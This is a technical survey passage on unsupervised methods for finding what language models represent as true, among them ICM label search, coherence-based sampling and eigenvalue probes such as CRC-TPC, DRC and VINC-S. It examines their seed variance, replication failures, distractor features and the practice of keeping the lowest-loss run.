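Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM) searches for a set of labels instead of training a probe, and uses the language model itself to measure how well the labels fit together. Wen and colleagues released it in June 2025 and revised the paper in January 2026. Each run produces a labelled dataset, which a researcher can put into a prompt as worked examples or use for fine-tuning. A run starts from a few random labels and makes random choices at every step, so ICM has more sources of seed variance than CCS, which varies mainly because of its random starting weights.

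### What the score rewards

An example in ICM is a text such as a maths problem with a proposed solution, followed by "I think this Claim is" and the label "True" or "False". To measure how predictable one label is, ICM puts all the other labelled examples into the prompt and takes the probability that the model gives to that label. Mutual predictability is the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities:

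P(D) = Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all other labelled examples in D)

The highest possible value is zero, which would mean the model can predict every label from the rest with certainty. Labels that follow a concept the model has learned well should score close to zero. But so should a degenerate solution in which every label is "True", because a model that has just seen a hundred examples labelled "True" will predict the same label for the next one.

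The researcher therefore adds simple logical rules. On GSM8K and TruthfulQA, two different answers to the same question can't both be true. On Alpaca, "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" can't both be true. With I(D) as the number of contradictions, the full score is

U(D) = α·P(D) − I(D)

Wen and colleagues start with α = 50, which makes the penalty for contradictions very small. The sum counts each contradictory pair twice, so one contradiction lowers U by two points. Raising the probability of a single label from 0.50 to 0.52 increases U by about as much. It is therefore unsurprising that maximising U alone left many contradictions and that the algorithm needs a separate step to repair them.

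Labelling every statement "False" breaks none of the rules given above for GSM8K or TruthfulQA. On Alpaca, Wen and colleagues require the two statements in a pair to have opposite labels, which rules out labelling everything "True" or everything "False" but still allows the exact reverse of the correct labels. Only what the model has learned about the words "True" and "False" favours the correct labels over their reverse. This is an advantage over CCS, whose loss is the same for both.

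### The search and its random choices

The search starts by giving random labels to eight randomly chosen examples. At each step it picks an example, which may already have a label, and assigns the label that is more probable under the model given the current set. It then repairs any contradictions this has caused by picking a contradictory pair, trying every consistent combination of labels for the two examples, and keeping the one with the highest score. Finally, it compares the scores of the new and old sets.

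The search accepts the new set if the score has risen. If the score has fallen, the search accepts the set with probability exp(Δ/T), where Δ is the (negative) change in the score and T is a temperature that falls during the search. This rule comes from simulated annealing, a standard method that allows changes that lower the score early on to avoid getting stuck.

| Random choice | How it can steer the result |
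|---|---|
| The first eight examples and their labels | They are the only context for the first new labels |
| The next example to label | Examples labelled early influence all later ones |
| The contradictory pair to repair first | One repair can change the score of the alternatives in the next |
| Whether to accept a lower score | A run can keep a label that another run rejects |

The search always gives a new example the more probable label rather than drawing one at random, so two runs with the same current set and the same next example would give that example the same label.

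At a temperature of 10, a drop of one point passes with probability e^(−0.1), or about 90%. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability is e^(−2), or about 14%. The second figure only illustrates the rule, because the published schedule never gets that far in practice. After n steps the temperature is

T = max(0.01, 10/(1 + 0.99·log n))

If the cooling schedule uses natural logarithms, the temperature is still about 1.3 after 1,000 steps, and the search then accepts a one-point drop in score 46% of the time. The temperature would take about 200 million steps to reach 0.5. In the runs for which Wen and colleagues counted the steps, the search needed two to four per example.

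A drop of one point is also tiny on this scale. A new label always adds a negative term to the sum, so a label the model gives a probability of 90% lowers the score by 5.3 points by itself. If it leaves the other labels' probabilities unchanged, it has a 59% chance of being accepted at the first step and less than a 2% chance after 1,000 steps. A label with a probability of 60% lowers the score by 25.5 points and has little chance even at the start. Later in the search, a new label must usually make the existing ones more predictable to be accepted. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that a large α can cause frequent rejections, and they sometimes lower it to 20 or 30 when the search is slow.

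### How many labels to start with

Preliminary tests by Wen and colleagues showed that the number of starting labels matters. When they labelled every example at the start, either at random or with the model's zero-shot answers, the search often got trapped. When they started with no labels, accuracy was close to chance because the model had too little context to understand the task. Starting with about eight random labels often worked well. They don't report success rates for these three choices.

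When the search starts from eight random labels, all eight are wrong in one start in 256, and at least six are wrong in about one in seven, before any repairs. Wen and colleagues compared random starting labels with entirely correct and entirely wrong ones on TruthfulQA, using Llama 3.1 8B. Random starts gave about the same average accuracy as correct ones, with slightly more variance, and entirely wrong starts caused only a moderate drop. Their explanation is that the search can revisit and correct early labels.

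This is good evidence that the starting labels alone rarely ruin a run on TruthfulQA, though the test covers one dataset and the smaller of the paper's two open models. Bad starting labels may also do less harm on TruthfulQA than on most datasets, for reasons found in a later replication.

Wen and colleagues use a different version of the search for large datasets, and they applied it to Claude 4 Sonnet. It starts with the model's own labels for every example, a kind of start from which the original search often got stuck. It then divides the data at random into several parts, fine-tunes a model on all but one, and uses that model to relabel the remaining part. Relabelling a whole part at a time may make it easier to recover from a bad start, but they report no comparison of seeds for this version.

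### Accuracy over three runs

The table shows percent accuracy on the test questions. The zero-shot figures come from the base models without fine-tuning, and the last two columns come from models fine-tuned on either ICM's labels or human-provided labels. The GSM8K results are for the 8B model, and the others are for the 70B model.

| Dataset | Zero-shot | ICM labels | Human-provided labels |
|---|---|---|---|
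| TruthfulQA | 60 | 90.9 ± 0.6 | 92.0 ± 1.0 |
| GSM8K | 48 | 77.0 ± 0.8 | 78.1 ± 0.5 |
| Alpaca | 50 | 68.0 ± 0.7 | 65.5 ± 0.6 |

For TruthfulQA and GSM8K, the last column uses the benchmarks' correct labels. For Alpaca, it uses labels from single annotators, while the test labels are majority votes of four people, so ICM can score higher than the human labels.

The gains over zero-shot answers are far too large to be seed variance or sampling error. The small spreads are much weaker evidence that ICM is stable. Three successes in three runs are compatible with a method that fails more often than it works. A standard deviation from three runs is also very imprecise. If ± 0.8 is a standard deviation and the results follow a bell curve, the 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation runs from 0.4 to about 5 points.

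It is also unclear how much of the spread comes from the search. Models fine-tuned on correct labels vary by 0.5 to 1.0 points, even though their labels involve no search. The ICM spreads are about the same size, so fine-tuning could account for most of them. Wen and colleagues don't say whether each of the three runs repeated the search or only the fine-tuning.

According to Wen and colleagues, the best runs are often just as good without the logical rules, but fewer runs succeed and the variance increases because more of them collapse into a uniform labelling. This happened rarely on TruthfulQA but almost every time on Alpaca.

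Comparing runs by the accuracy of their labels can also be misleading. Wen and colleagues added random errors to correct labels until they were exactly as accurate as ICM's, then used both sets as worked examples. Llama models always did better with ICM's labels. Two runs with equally accurate labels could therefore produce models of different quality if only one set's errors form a pattern.

### Poems about the sun

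Wen and colleagues also built a task on which ICM should fail. They used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write pairs of poems in which only one poem contains the word "sun", and they defined that poem as the better one. ICM, run with Llama 3.1 70B and given no hint of this preference, did no better than chance at labeling which poem was better.

The model can recognise the word "sun", so the information was available. But nothing connects the word to the model's idea of a good poem, and labels based on some ordinary standard of quality would presumably be easier to predict from one another. New seeds wouldn't solve this, because the search wouldn't favour the sun labels even if it reached them. An accuracy of 50% also doesn't show whether the runs agreed with one another. Their labels might all have followed the same standard of quality, or a different one in each run.

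### One best set of labels or several

A search might reach an equally good result from any start if it ran long enough. Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, prove something close to this for a method related to ICM. They define the coherence of a set of answers as the logarithm of the probability that the model gives the whole set when it reads the answers one after another. ICM instead predicts each label from all the others, so they call ICM a closely related variant.

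Their method is Gibbs sampling, which repeatedly picks a question at random and draws a new answer from the model's probabilities, given the current answers to all the other questions. As the number of steps goes to infinity, the probability that the sampler is at a given set of answers becomes proportional to 2^(βχ), where χ is the coherence of the set and β controls how strongly the sampling is weighted towards coherent sets. This holds for any starting set, provided the sampler can get from every set to every other by changing one answer at a time. When β is very large, nearly all the probability lies on the most coherent set, or is shared equally if several sets tie.

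The theorem therefore predicts a single distribution over answer sets rather than one best set. Qiu and colleagues warn that coherence may have several peaks and that the sampler can take a very long time to move between them, especially when β is large.

Their sauce example can be used to calculate how long the sampler takes to reach the most coherent set of labels. The example asks which sauce to use on burgers and which to use on fries. Mayonnaise on both is the most coherent set, with a probability of 30%. Mustard or some other sauce on burgers, combined with ketchup or some other sauce on fries, gives four more sets with a probability of just under 17.5% each. The remaining four sets, with mayonnaise on only one of the two, are very improbable, but the sampler has to pass through one of them to get from mustard and ketchup to mayonnaise on both.

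If each of those has a probability of 0.1%, the crossing takes about 700 steps on average with β = 1 and about 120,000 with β = 2. These numbers follow from the example but aren't in the paper. Runs of 100 steps would mostly end on the side where they started, even though the theorem is true and the example has only two questions, while a real dataset has hundreds.

The theorem doesn't cover ICM, because ICM always proposes the more probable label, adds examples as it goes and lowers the temperature. The theory also doesn't guarantee that the most coherent answers are true. Its main result on accuracy assumes some correct labels, and shows that a lower bound on accuracy is highest when the model's probabilities are as close as possible to those that generated the data. Qiu and colleagues point out that this doesn't make coherence the best criterion in practice. They conjecture, but haven't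 proved, that coherence alone can serve the same purpose without a separate term for accuracy on the labels.

Their experiment used many more seeds than any of the ICM studies. They ran the sampler for 40 rounds on school maths problems with a 1-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2, using 100 seeds and a new sample of 100 problems for each seed. In the best of four settings, average accuracy rose from 24.9% to 35.6%. The standard errors, 0.48 points at the start and 0.80 at the end, imply standard deviations across seeds of 4.8 and 8.0 points.

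Part of this spread is sampling error, because each seed was run on its own set of problems. Sampling error alone would produce a standard deviation of about 4.3 points at the start, which is nearly all of the observed spread, and 4.8 points at the end. Differences that arose during the search would account for the remaining spread at the end, about 6 points. The improvement from start to end had a standard deviation of 7.7 points. If the improvements were normally distributed, about one run in twelve ended less accurate than it started.

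In preliminary tests, some runs collapsed and the variance across seeds was much higher. Before these runs, Qiu and colleagues improved stability by drawing half of the new answers using the original context instead of the current one. Accuracy peaked partway through, at 45.9% on average, but finding each run's peak requires the correct answers.

*A Jury, Not an Electorate* (2026) describes another label-free method, in which one solution dominates with one kind of input and several compete with another. The method estimates the reliability of several language models from their answers to the same questions. It uses expectation-maximisation (EM), which alternates between estimating the right answers and estimating each model's reliability. With answer distributions sampled from the models, 247 of 250 runs reached the same solution and the other three reached a degenerate one that fitted the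 data far worse, so random starts were harmless. With a single answer from each model, all ten data splits had a degenerate solution that fitted better than the one reached from the usual start, so a more thorough search could have made the result worse. In that degenerate solution, the strongest models received such low reliabilities that their votes counted against an answer.

### Attempts to reproduce ICM

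In *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues tried to reproduce ICM in January 2026 with the official code. On Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46% before the search had labelled all 256 examples. On the task of guessing which blog post a man had written, accuracy reached about 65% and then fell to about 60%. Wen and colleagues confirmed that the settings were the same as in the original experiments. Other researchers reported similar problems to Shrivastava and Qi's team.

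Stopping each search at its peak would have given a much better result for Alpaca, but Shrivastava and colleagues point out that this requires labels. They don't report how many seeds they tried, so these failures don't establish a failure rate. The failures do show that the official code can fail with the original settings, which three successful runs could not rule out. Fabien Roger is an author of both works, so the team isn't fully independent, but if anything that makes the negative result more credible. Wen and colleagues report that one of them reproduced their findings with different code on the base model of Claude 3.5 Haiku.

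The replication also found that ICM's results on TruthfulQA are not entirely label-free, because the consistency rule Wen and colleagues used for this dataset depends on the correct labels. Any two answers to a question must receive the same label if both are true or both are false, and different labels otherwise. For example, London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg are all wrong answers to a question about the biggest city in Europe that doesn't host its national government, so all four must receive the same label. If the model correctly labels London false, the other three must be labeled false too. The rule probably reduces seed variance, because it leaves the search far fewer choices, and it may explain part of the resistance to wrong starting labels.

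Shrivastava and colleagues then tested how much of ICM's benefit simpler methods could provide. Worked examples with random labels closed 53 to 93% of the gap between zero-shot answers and many examples with correct labels. Bootstrapping, which uses the model's answers from one round as the worked examples for the next, closed 83 to 100% of the gap when combined with logical rules. On Alpaca, a single example with a random label came within one percentage point of correct labels.

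These results suggest that the elaborate search contributes less than the model's familiarity with the task and the logical rules. In the forum discussion of Wen and colleagues' paper, one commenter was first impressed by mutual predictability but came to doubt its importance after follow-up work. Another, who was replicating the project, found that consistency mattered much more. The simple methods also involve random choices, including which examples go into the prompt, but Shrivastava and colleagues don't report how much these methods' results vary across seeds.

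Long running times help explain why no one has published a large seed study of ICM. At every step, the model recomputes the probability of each label in the set, so the total work grows with the square of the number of examples. Labelling 256 examples with Llama 3.1 70B took hours on four high-end processors. If each run took seven hours, fifty seeds would take about two weeks on the same processors.

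### Label search for opinions

ICM has worked better for predicting opinions. Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026) used it in *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* to label survey answers according to the views of a particular country or political group. Feng also co-wrote the original ICM paper. With Llama 3.1 70B, prompts with ICM's labels reached 71.7% accuracy on one survey dataset and 81.9% on another, compared with 71.2% and 81.0% for prompts with correct labels. But with the smallest model, OLMo-3-7B, prompts with ICM's labels did worse than zero-shot prompts on three of four datasets.

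Mahbub and colleagues repeated the search from several random seeds and kept the highest-scoring labels. This removes most of the information about how often a single run succeeds, as with the ten CCS runs of Burns and colleagues. Their results also show that coherent labels need not be true, since the same search can find what Republicans or people in Turkey think, depending on the prompt.

Results for Nigeria, one of the weakest cases, suggest that fixing a few labels can redirect the search. Mahbub and colleagues first got accuracy near 50% with no labels fixed. They then fixed the labels of four questions, choosing the one the model was least certain about in each quarter of the data. Accuracy rose to 70% while the coherence score fell, so the unconstrained search had found labels that were more coherent but less accurate. When they chose the four questions at random, accuracy was 42%.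 However, all of these runs used the same seed, so they don't show how much accuracy would have changed with a new seed and no fixed labels.

### Stress tests of label search

Canavan and colleagues came closest to testing ICM with distractors in their 2026 stress tests, but they used bootstrapping instead because it had produced similarly accurate labels with much less compute. On the political statements described earlier, bootstrapping followed political leaning, as most of the other methods did. On the news comments, though, it was the only method that didn't favour toxicity when the question was about sexual explicitness. A distractor that misleads probes therefore doesn't always mislead a search that works through the prompt.

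Unbalanced data also caused problems. When 99% or all of the training examples were safe command sequences, no method that relied on those examples exceeded an AUROC of 0.75. A probe trained with labels on an easier task, comparing numbers, reached 0.87 with the 70B model because it didn't use the unbalanced data. On GSM8K, compared with training on balanced data, CCS did much worse when all of the training solutions were correct, but as well or better when all of them were wrong. Canavan and colleagues found the result with wrong solutions surprising, since normalisation should remove the information about truth in both cases.

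They also mixed maths solutions with political opinions that have no correct answer, to see whether the methods would be less confident about the opinions. Bootstrapping separated right from wrong solutions well but gave similarly confident scores to the opinions. A search for coherent labels can thus give a confident answer to a question that has no correct one, and agreement between runs would not make that answer more meaningful.

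## Methods without a random start

A CCS run depends on its seed because the random starting point determines which local minimum gradient descent reaches. Some objectives can be optimized without this search. Suppose the score of a direction w is wᵀAw, where A is a symmetric matrix computed from the activations. The unit vector w with the highest score is an eigenvector of A, meaning that Aw = λw for some number λ, and its score is the eigenvalue λ. Standard software finds the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue, and two runs on the same data give the same direction apart from its sign.

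CRC-TPC works this way, with the covariance of the within-pair differences as A. In the earlier illustration with two features, CCS finds each feature in some of its runs, but CRC-TPC would find the stronger one every time, whether that is truth or the distractor.

### Two eigenvalue methods

Schouten and Bloem designed two methods that pursue the aim of CCS in this form. For a direction w, let z⁺ = w·φ̃(x⁺) and z⁻ = w·φ̃(x⁻) be the scores of the two halves of a contrast pair. Along an ideal truth direction, the two scores are equal and opposite, so their sum is zero. But the sum is also small along any direction in which the activations hardly vary, so the methods compare it with the overall spread. Both quantities are averages over all pairs:

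S = mean of (z⁺ + z⁻)²  and  V = mean of (z⁺)² + (z⁻)²

Difference-Relative Contrast (DRC) looks for the direction with the lowest S − V, and Ratio-Relative Contrast (RRC) for the one with the lowest S/V.

Multiplying out the square in S shows that S − V is the mean of 2z⁺z⁻. DRC therefore finds the direction along which the product of the two scores is most negative on average. If X⁺ and X⁻ are matrices with one row of activations per pair, DRC solves

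(X⁺ᵀX⁻ + X⁻ᵀX⁺)w = λw

and takes the eigenvector with the lowest eigenvalue. RRC solves

(X⁺ + X⁻)ᵀ(X⁺ + X⁻)w = λ(X⁺ᵀX⁺ + X⁻ᵀX⁻)w

where λ is the ratio S/V. The ratio is 0 if the two halves always have opposite scores, 2 if they have the same score, and about 1 if their scores are equally spread and unrelated.

Schouten and Bloem also tried a method that starts from the difference z⁺ − z⁻, which should vary as much as possible. They hoped this would produce a second kind of direction, where shifting an activation along it makes the model treat a false text as true. But the algebra gives the same directions in reverse order, so neither method can distinguish that direction from the one that best separates true texts from false ones.

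CRC-TPC maximises the mean of (z⁺ − z⁻)², which equals V minus the mean of 2z⁺z⁻. It therefore rewards a wide overall spread as well as opposite scores. The table uses invented numbers to show how this can change the result.

| Direction | V | S | CRC-TPC (highest chosen) | DRC: S − V (lowest chosen) | RRC: S/V (lowest chosen) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth, halves opposite | 2 | 0 | 4 | −2 | 0 |
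| Wide spread, halves unrelated | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| Topic, halves identical | 18 | 36 | 0 | 18 | 2 |
| Faint feature, halves opposite | 0.02 | 0 | 0.04 | −0.02 | 0 |

CRC-TPC selects the second direction, although that direction is unrelated to the contrast. DRC selects truth. RRC can't separate truth from the faint feature because it doesn't account for how prominent a feature is.

Burns and colleagues point out that the variance along a direction in a network's activations isn't intrinsic to how the network behaves, since one could stretch the direction and adjust the later layers to compensate. They therefore tested a second clustering method, which looks for a direction along which the differences form two tight groups, regardless of scale. It averaged 70.2% accuracy, about the same as CRC-TPC, but its search needed 20 random starts. RRC is also independent of scale and needs no random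 starts. However, if there are fewer pairs than dimensions, many directions have a ratio of exactly zero by accident, as with the consistency term of CCS. RRC then needs more data or fewer dimensions.

### Accuracy compared with CCS runs

Schouten and Bloem tested both methods on the activations they had used for their thirty CCS runs. CRC-TPC, DRC and RRC all came within two points of the median CCS run in ten of the eighteen settings. The table gives percentages for the other eight settings and for the two RTE settings, where CCS varied widely between runs.

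| Dataset and token | CCS lowest / median / highest | CRC-TPC | DRC | RRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number comparisons, full stop | 92 / 92 / 92 | 56 | 93 | 94 |
| City locations, full stop | 98 / 98 / 99 | 51 | 99 | 99 |
| Amazon, full stop | 92 / 93 / 93 | 53 | 93 | 93 |
| EntailmentBank, answer word | 84 / 86 / 87 | 82 | 84 | 86 |
| EntailmentBank, full stop | 48 / 93 / 94 | 86 | 89 | 90 |
| SNLI, answer word | 49 / 86 / 90 | 77 | 82 | 73 |
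| SNLI, full stop | 81 / 85 / 93 | 81 | 87 | 87 |
| COPA, answer word | 51 / 55 / 68 | 54 | 53 | 52 |
| RTE, answer word | 46 / 50 / 61 | 49 | 50 | 50 |
| RTE, full stop | 45 / 57 / 68 | 58 | 58 | 56 |

DRC and RRC match CCS where CCS is stable and accurate. Whether CCS works depends on the seed in two settings, EntailmentBank at the full stop and SNLI at the answer word. In both, DRC and RRC score below the median CCS run but above the mean that Schouten and Bloem report for CCS (82% and 71%, respectively). Switching to DRC in these settings therefore avoids the worst CCS runs, but a single CCS run would more often than not score higher.

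On SNLI at the answer word, DRC and RRC differ by nine points. Each gives the same result every time, so the result now varies with the choice of formula instead of the seed. Without labels, a researcher could see that the two methods disagree but not which is more accurate.

On COPA and RTE, neither method does better than 58%. The random start wasn't the main problem on these datasets, and removing it doesn't help.

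### Repeatable wrong answers

CRC-TPC scores 51% on city locations at the full stop, and repeating it on the same activations would always give the same score. But the second principal component of the differences is right on 97% of the questions. For number comparisons, the first accurate component is the fourth, at 94%. Schouten and Bloem think the top component in these cases is a direction with high overall variance, like the second row of the invented table.

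Burns and colleagues had already seen a large gap on T0, the model they left out of their averages. CRC-TPC scored 65.3% on it, against 77.6% for CCS and 79.0% for the clustering method with random starts.

In *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, Vicidomini (2026) studied Qwen2.5-1.5B using pairs such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet". The method takes the main direction of the differences between the two sentences' activations. Writing the pairs requires knowing which sentence is true, but the calculation doesn't use that knowledge, because each difference d adds ddᵀ to the matrix used to find the direction, and swapping the sentences changes d to −d, which leaves ddᵀ the same. On 45 pairs of well-known facts, the direction reached an AUROC of 0.938, compared with 0.989 for a probe trained with labels.

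The result changed when Vicidomini mixed in pairs of negated statements. The main direction then had a cosine similarity of 0.959 with a direction that separates statements by whether they would be true without the "not", and only 0.157 with the general truth direction. A classifier that splits statements along the direction that ignores the "not" is right about plain statements and wrong about negated ones, so it would score about 50% on an even mixture.

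This happens because, in this model, the difference between true and false statements points in partly opposite directions for plain and negated statements, with a cosine similarity of −0.415. If the two differences are equally long, the variance is proportional to 1 + 0.415 along the misleading direction, where they disagree, and to 1 − 0.415 along the general truth direction, which they share. The first is about 2.4 times the second.

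Schouten and Bloem got the opposite order when they applied DRC to Llama-2-7b, using city statements with and without negation. They formed all six pairs among the four versions of each statement. The first eigenvector separated true statements from false ones, the second separated them by whether they would be true without the negation, and the third by whether they contained a negation. The two experiments differ in model and choice of pairs, so it isn't clear which difference put truth first.

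### What the eigenvalues reveal

An eigenvalue method also gives further directions, each with its own eigenvalue. In the difference-based version of DRC, a large eigenvalue means that the two halves of the pairs have strongly opposed scores along its direction. If the pairs differ in only one feature, the first eigenvalue should be much larger than the rest.

Schouten and Bloem plotted the ten largest eigenvalues for each dataset at the answer word. For Amazon reviews, the first clearly exceeds the others. For COPA, the first two stand out, and for SNLI the values fall off even more gradually. They report that CCS was consistently less reliable on datasets with flatter spectra. Researchers can compute the spectrum without labels, so they could treat a flat one as a warning that the pairs contrast more than one feature.

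The warning has no published threshold, and it comes from comparing plots for nine datasets on one model. It can also fail to appear when runs are unstable. In the two-feature illustration, the eigenvalues are proportional to the squares of the features' strengths. When truth is twice as strong as the distractor, its eigenvalue is four times as large, so one direction clearly dominates the spectrum, yet about 30% of CCS runs still find the distractor. If the distractor is stronger, the spectrum looks just as clear, but the first direction is wrong.

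A flat spectrum is a problem for the eigenvalue methods too, because a new sample of questions changes the matrix A slightly. Suppose the two largest eigenvalues are 1 and 0.5. If the new sample adds 0.02 to the entries of A that link their directions, the top eigenvector turns by about 2 degrees. If the eigenvalues are 1 and 0.98, the same change turns it by about 32 degrees. DRC has no seed variance, but on a dataset like SNLI its answers may still depend on which questions the researcher drew. Schouten and Bloem give one accuracy per setting, so the size of this effect is unknown.

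### Sentiment in COPA

To find out what the directions behind the two large eigenvalues for COPA represent, Schouten and Bloem read the questions whose answers had the most strongly opposed scores on the first direction. One begins "The host served dinner to his guests" and offers two possible effects. The answer that the guests went hungry scored 3.2, and the answer that they were gracious scored −2.3. In another, a man cuts in front of the narrator in a long line. Confronting him scored 2.3, and smiling at him scored −2.9. The more unpleasant event scored higher, whether or not it was more plausible. When both answers scored almost the same, as in a question about a driver who pushes the gas pedal, neither event was clearly more pleasant.

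The second direction predicted the correct answer on 70% of the questions, compared with 53% for the first. The best of the thirty CCS runs reached 68%. COPA has only 500 questions, so the two-point difference is within sampling error, but the second direction is clearly better than a typical CCS run.

Schouten and Bloem inferred from striking examples that the first direction tracked sentiment, though they didn't measure this. They could do so without labels, but they needed labels to learn that the second direction predicted the answer better. Without them, the spectrum would have shown two candidates and ranked the wrong one first. Someone who knew that sentiment was irrelevant could have rejected the first candidate by reading examples. That works only if people can recognise the distractor, and it doesn't establish that the next direction represents truth.

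### Adding further criteria

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, published an extension of CRC-TPC called VINC-S in 2024. It was meant to be more robust than CCS, which could need many trials before it produced a good probe. The name stands for the four criteria that the method combines:

- variance: scores should differ widely between questions;
- invariance: paraphrases of a statement should have nearly the same score;
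- negative covariance: when one half of a pair scores high, the other should score low;
- supervision: if some labels are available, the average true statement and the average false one should be far apart.

Each criterion has the form wᵀAw with its own matrix A, so optimizing any weighted sum of them is also an eigenvalue problem. CRC-TPC gives equal weight to variance and negative covariance, while DRC uses only negative covariance.

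EleutherAI tested VINC-S on twelve tasks with models that had learned to answer truthfully when the prompt mentioned "Alice" and to make systematic errors when it mentioned "Bob". It trained the probes on easy questions with "Alice" in the prompt and tested them on hard questions with "Bob". Averaged over all layers, the best VINC-S settings reached an AUROC of 0.648, compared with 0.611 for CRC-TPC and 0.63 for the line between the average true and the average false statement, which requires labels. The gains are small, and choosing the best of many settings by the same measure will have inflated them. EleutherAI calls the empirical side of the project largely unsuccessful.

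The best settings all included variance and left out negative covariance, since negative covariance lowered the average over layers. DRC does nearly the reverse, keeping only the negative covariance. The tests measured different things, because Schouten and Bloem trained and tested on the same kind of text, while EleutherAI trained on truthful contexts and tested on untruthful ones. Still, the two results support different choices of matrix, and the eigenvalue calculation can't determine which to use.

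VINC-S also leaves the sign undetermined, and EleutherAI used labelled examples to choose it. For CRC-TPC, Canavan and colleagues likewise chose the sign with the higher AUROC, and they used the layer where CCS had performed best on unmodified maths problems. Labels can thus influence a method's results even if the method computes its direction without them.

An earlier form, VINC, lacks the supervision term. *CCS-Lib* (Laurito, Belrose and colleagues, 2025) describes a software package that trains VINC probes by default and offers CCS as an alternative.

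### Removing prominent features first

Cluster normalisation, from the 2024 study by Laurito and colleagues, changes the activations instead of the search. It addresses distractors such as "Banana" and "Shed", the random words added to film reviews. The method has four steps:

1. Average the activations of the two halves of each contrast pair.
2. Sort these averages into clusters with HDBSCAN, an algorithm that has no random start and chooses the number of clusters itself.
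3. Within each cluster, normalise the "positive" texts and the "negative" texts separately.
4. Train CCS, CRC-TPC or another probe on the result.

Averaging cancels the differences between the two halves, including which one is true, and leaves what they share, such as the word "Banana". Among the "Banana" reviews, the pairing of the answer with the extra word has the same value in every "positive" text, so normalising within clusters also removes that pairing, which ordinary normalisation does not.

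The table gives mean accuracies in percent for Mistral-7B, with 50 fits per setting.

| Distractor | Method | Ordinary normalisation | Cluster normalisation | Labelled ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | CCS | 53 | 77 | 94 |
| Random words | CRC-TPC | 51 | 81 | 94 |
| Alice's stated opinion | CCS | 56 | 77 | 85 |
| Alice's stated opinion | CRC-TPC | 68 | 69 | 85 |

With cluster normalisation, CRC-TPC achieves the large improvement for random words without any random start. But accuracy stays 13 to 17 points below the ceiling, and CRC-TPC gains almost nothing when the distractor is Alice's opinion. In the experiment with Alice's opinion, cluster normalisation made CCS worse on one of the six models, Phi-2. Laurito and colleagues suggest that Phi-2 may be less capable than the others.

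Cluster normalisation doesn't reduce the sensitivity to prompt wording. On CommonClaim, a set of statements that includes many common misconceptions, CCS scored 66% with the default prompt and 76% with the one that introduces Professor Smith. With cluster normalisation, the figures were 65% and 76%. CRC-TPC scored 66% with the default prompt and 79% with the Professor Smith prompt under either kind of normalisation, while a labelled probe reached 81% whatever the prompt. Laurito and colleagues conclude that there was no distractor to remove, and that the prompt had changed the truth feature itself.

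The method also depends on the averages containing no information about the correct answer, an assumption that Laurito and colleagues say needs further study. It could fail on film reviews, because both halves of a pair contain the same review. A model may well represent the review's sentiment in both, and averaging would preserve it. If the clusters then followed sentiment, every "positive" text in one cluster would be true and every "positive" text in the other false, so normalising within the clusters would remove truth just as it removes "Banana". The high accuracies on Mistral-7B suggest that this mostly didn't happen there, but someone without labels couldn't check whether the clusters followed a distractor or the answer.

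## Choosing the run with the lowest loss

A researcher with ten probes and no labels needs a way to choose one. Burns and colleagues trained CCS ten times in each setting and kept the run with the lowest unsupervised loss. Fry and colleagues followed the same rule. Burns and colleagues also used the loss to decide where to read activations in encoder-decoder models. CCS generally reached a lower loss on the encoder for T5 and UnifiedQA and on the decoder for T0, so they read the activations there.

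None of this requires labels, but it helps only if a lower loss goes with a more accurate probe. For the choice between encoder and decoder, the paper gives both accuracies only for UnifiedQA, where the option with the lower loss was about one point more accurate. A random choice would have had an even chance of picking the same option.

### Discarding failed runs

The loss can reveal a run that has learned nothing. If a probe gives every text the same probability k, its loss is

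(2k − 1)² + k² = 5k² − 4k + 1

The loss for a constant answer k is lowest at k = 0.4, where it equals 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.2. A run that ends training with a loss of 0.2 or more has therefore done no better on its own objective than the best constant answer, and a researcher can safely discard it.

The same calculation works for probes that do separate the two halves of a pair. If the two probabilities differ by δ, the loss on that pair is at least 0.2(1 − δ)². The minimum loss is 0.05 for a gap of 0.5 and 0.002 for a gap of 0.9. A very low average loss therefore guarantees that the probe gives clearly different probabilities to the halves of most pairs, but not that the true half gets the higher one.

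Keeping only the run with the lowest loss can also remove runs that mix several features. In the earlier example with truth and two equally strong distractors, about 35% of runs end at a majority vote of the three. If each feature has a strength of one and every probe has weights of length 10, a probe for a single feature has a loss of about 0.00004, while the best majority-vote probe has a loss of about 0.002. Ten restarts almost always include a single-feature probe, so choosing the lowest loss discards the majority votes.

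But the probes for the three features have the same loss. The chosen run follows truth a third of the time, compared with 22% for a single run. Average accuracy falls from about 70% to 67%, because the majority vote is right on 75% of the questions and a distractor is right on only half.

### The best of ten

Suppose a share q of all runs find truth and the rest find a distractor. If truth always has the lower loss, the lowest-loss run of ten misses truth only when all ten do, so it finds truth with probability 1 − (1 − q)¹⁰. If the distractor always has the lower loss, the lowest-loss run finds truth only when all ten do, which has probability q¹⁰. If the loss is unrelated to which feature a run finds, picking by loss is the same as picking at random, and the probability stays at q.

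| Share of runs that find truth (q) | Truth has the lower loss | Loss is unrelated | Distractor has the lower loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | 10% | practically 0% |
| 30% | 97% | 30% | 0.0006% |
| 50% | 99.9% | 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | over 99.9% | 70% | 2.8% |
| 90% | over 99.9% | 90% | 35% |

More restarts make the outer columns more extreme. If 90% of runs find truth but the distractor has the lower loss, the lowest-loss run out of a hundred finds truth only about 0.003% of the time, compared with 90% for a single run.

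In the illustration with two features, the more prominent feature has the lower loss when the probes have equal length. A probe of length c that points along truth, which has strength a, gives every question a score of size ac/2, so its loss is σ(−ac/2)². A probe of the same length that points along a distractor of strength b has a loss of σ(−bc/2)², which is lower whenever b is larger than a.

Small differences in strength then have a large effect on the best of ten runs. If the distractor is 10% stronger than truth, a single run still finds truth 47% of the time, but the best of ten finds it only 0.05% of the time. If truth is 10% stronger, a single run finds it 53% of the time and the best of ten 99.95%. If the distractor is twice as strong as truth, a single run finds truth 30% of the time and the best of ten about once in 200,000 times. Restarts therefore make the method more likely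 to find whichever feature is more prominent, and on these data the best of ten almost always gives the same answers as CRC-TPC.

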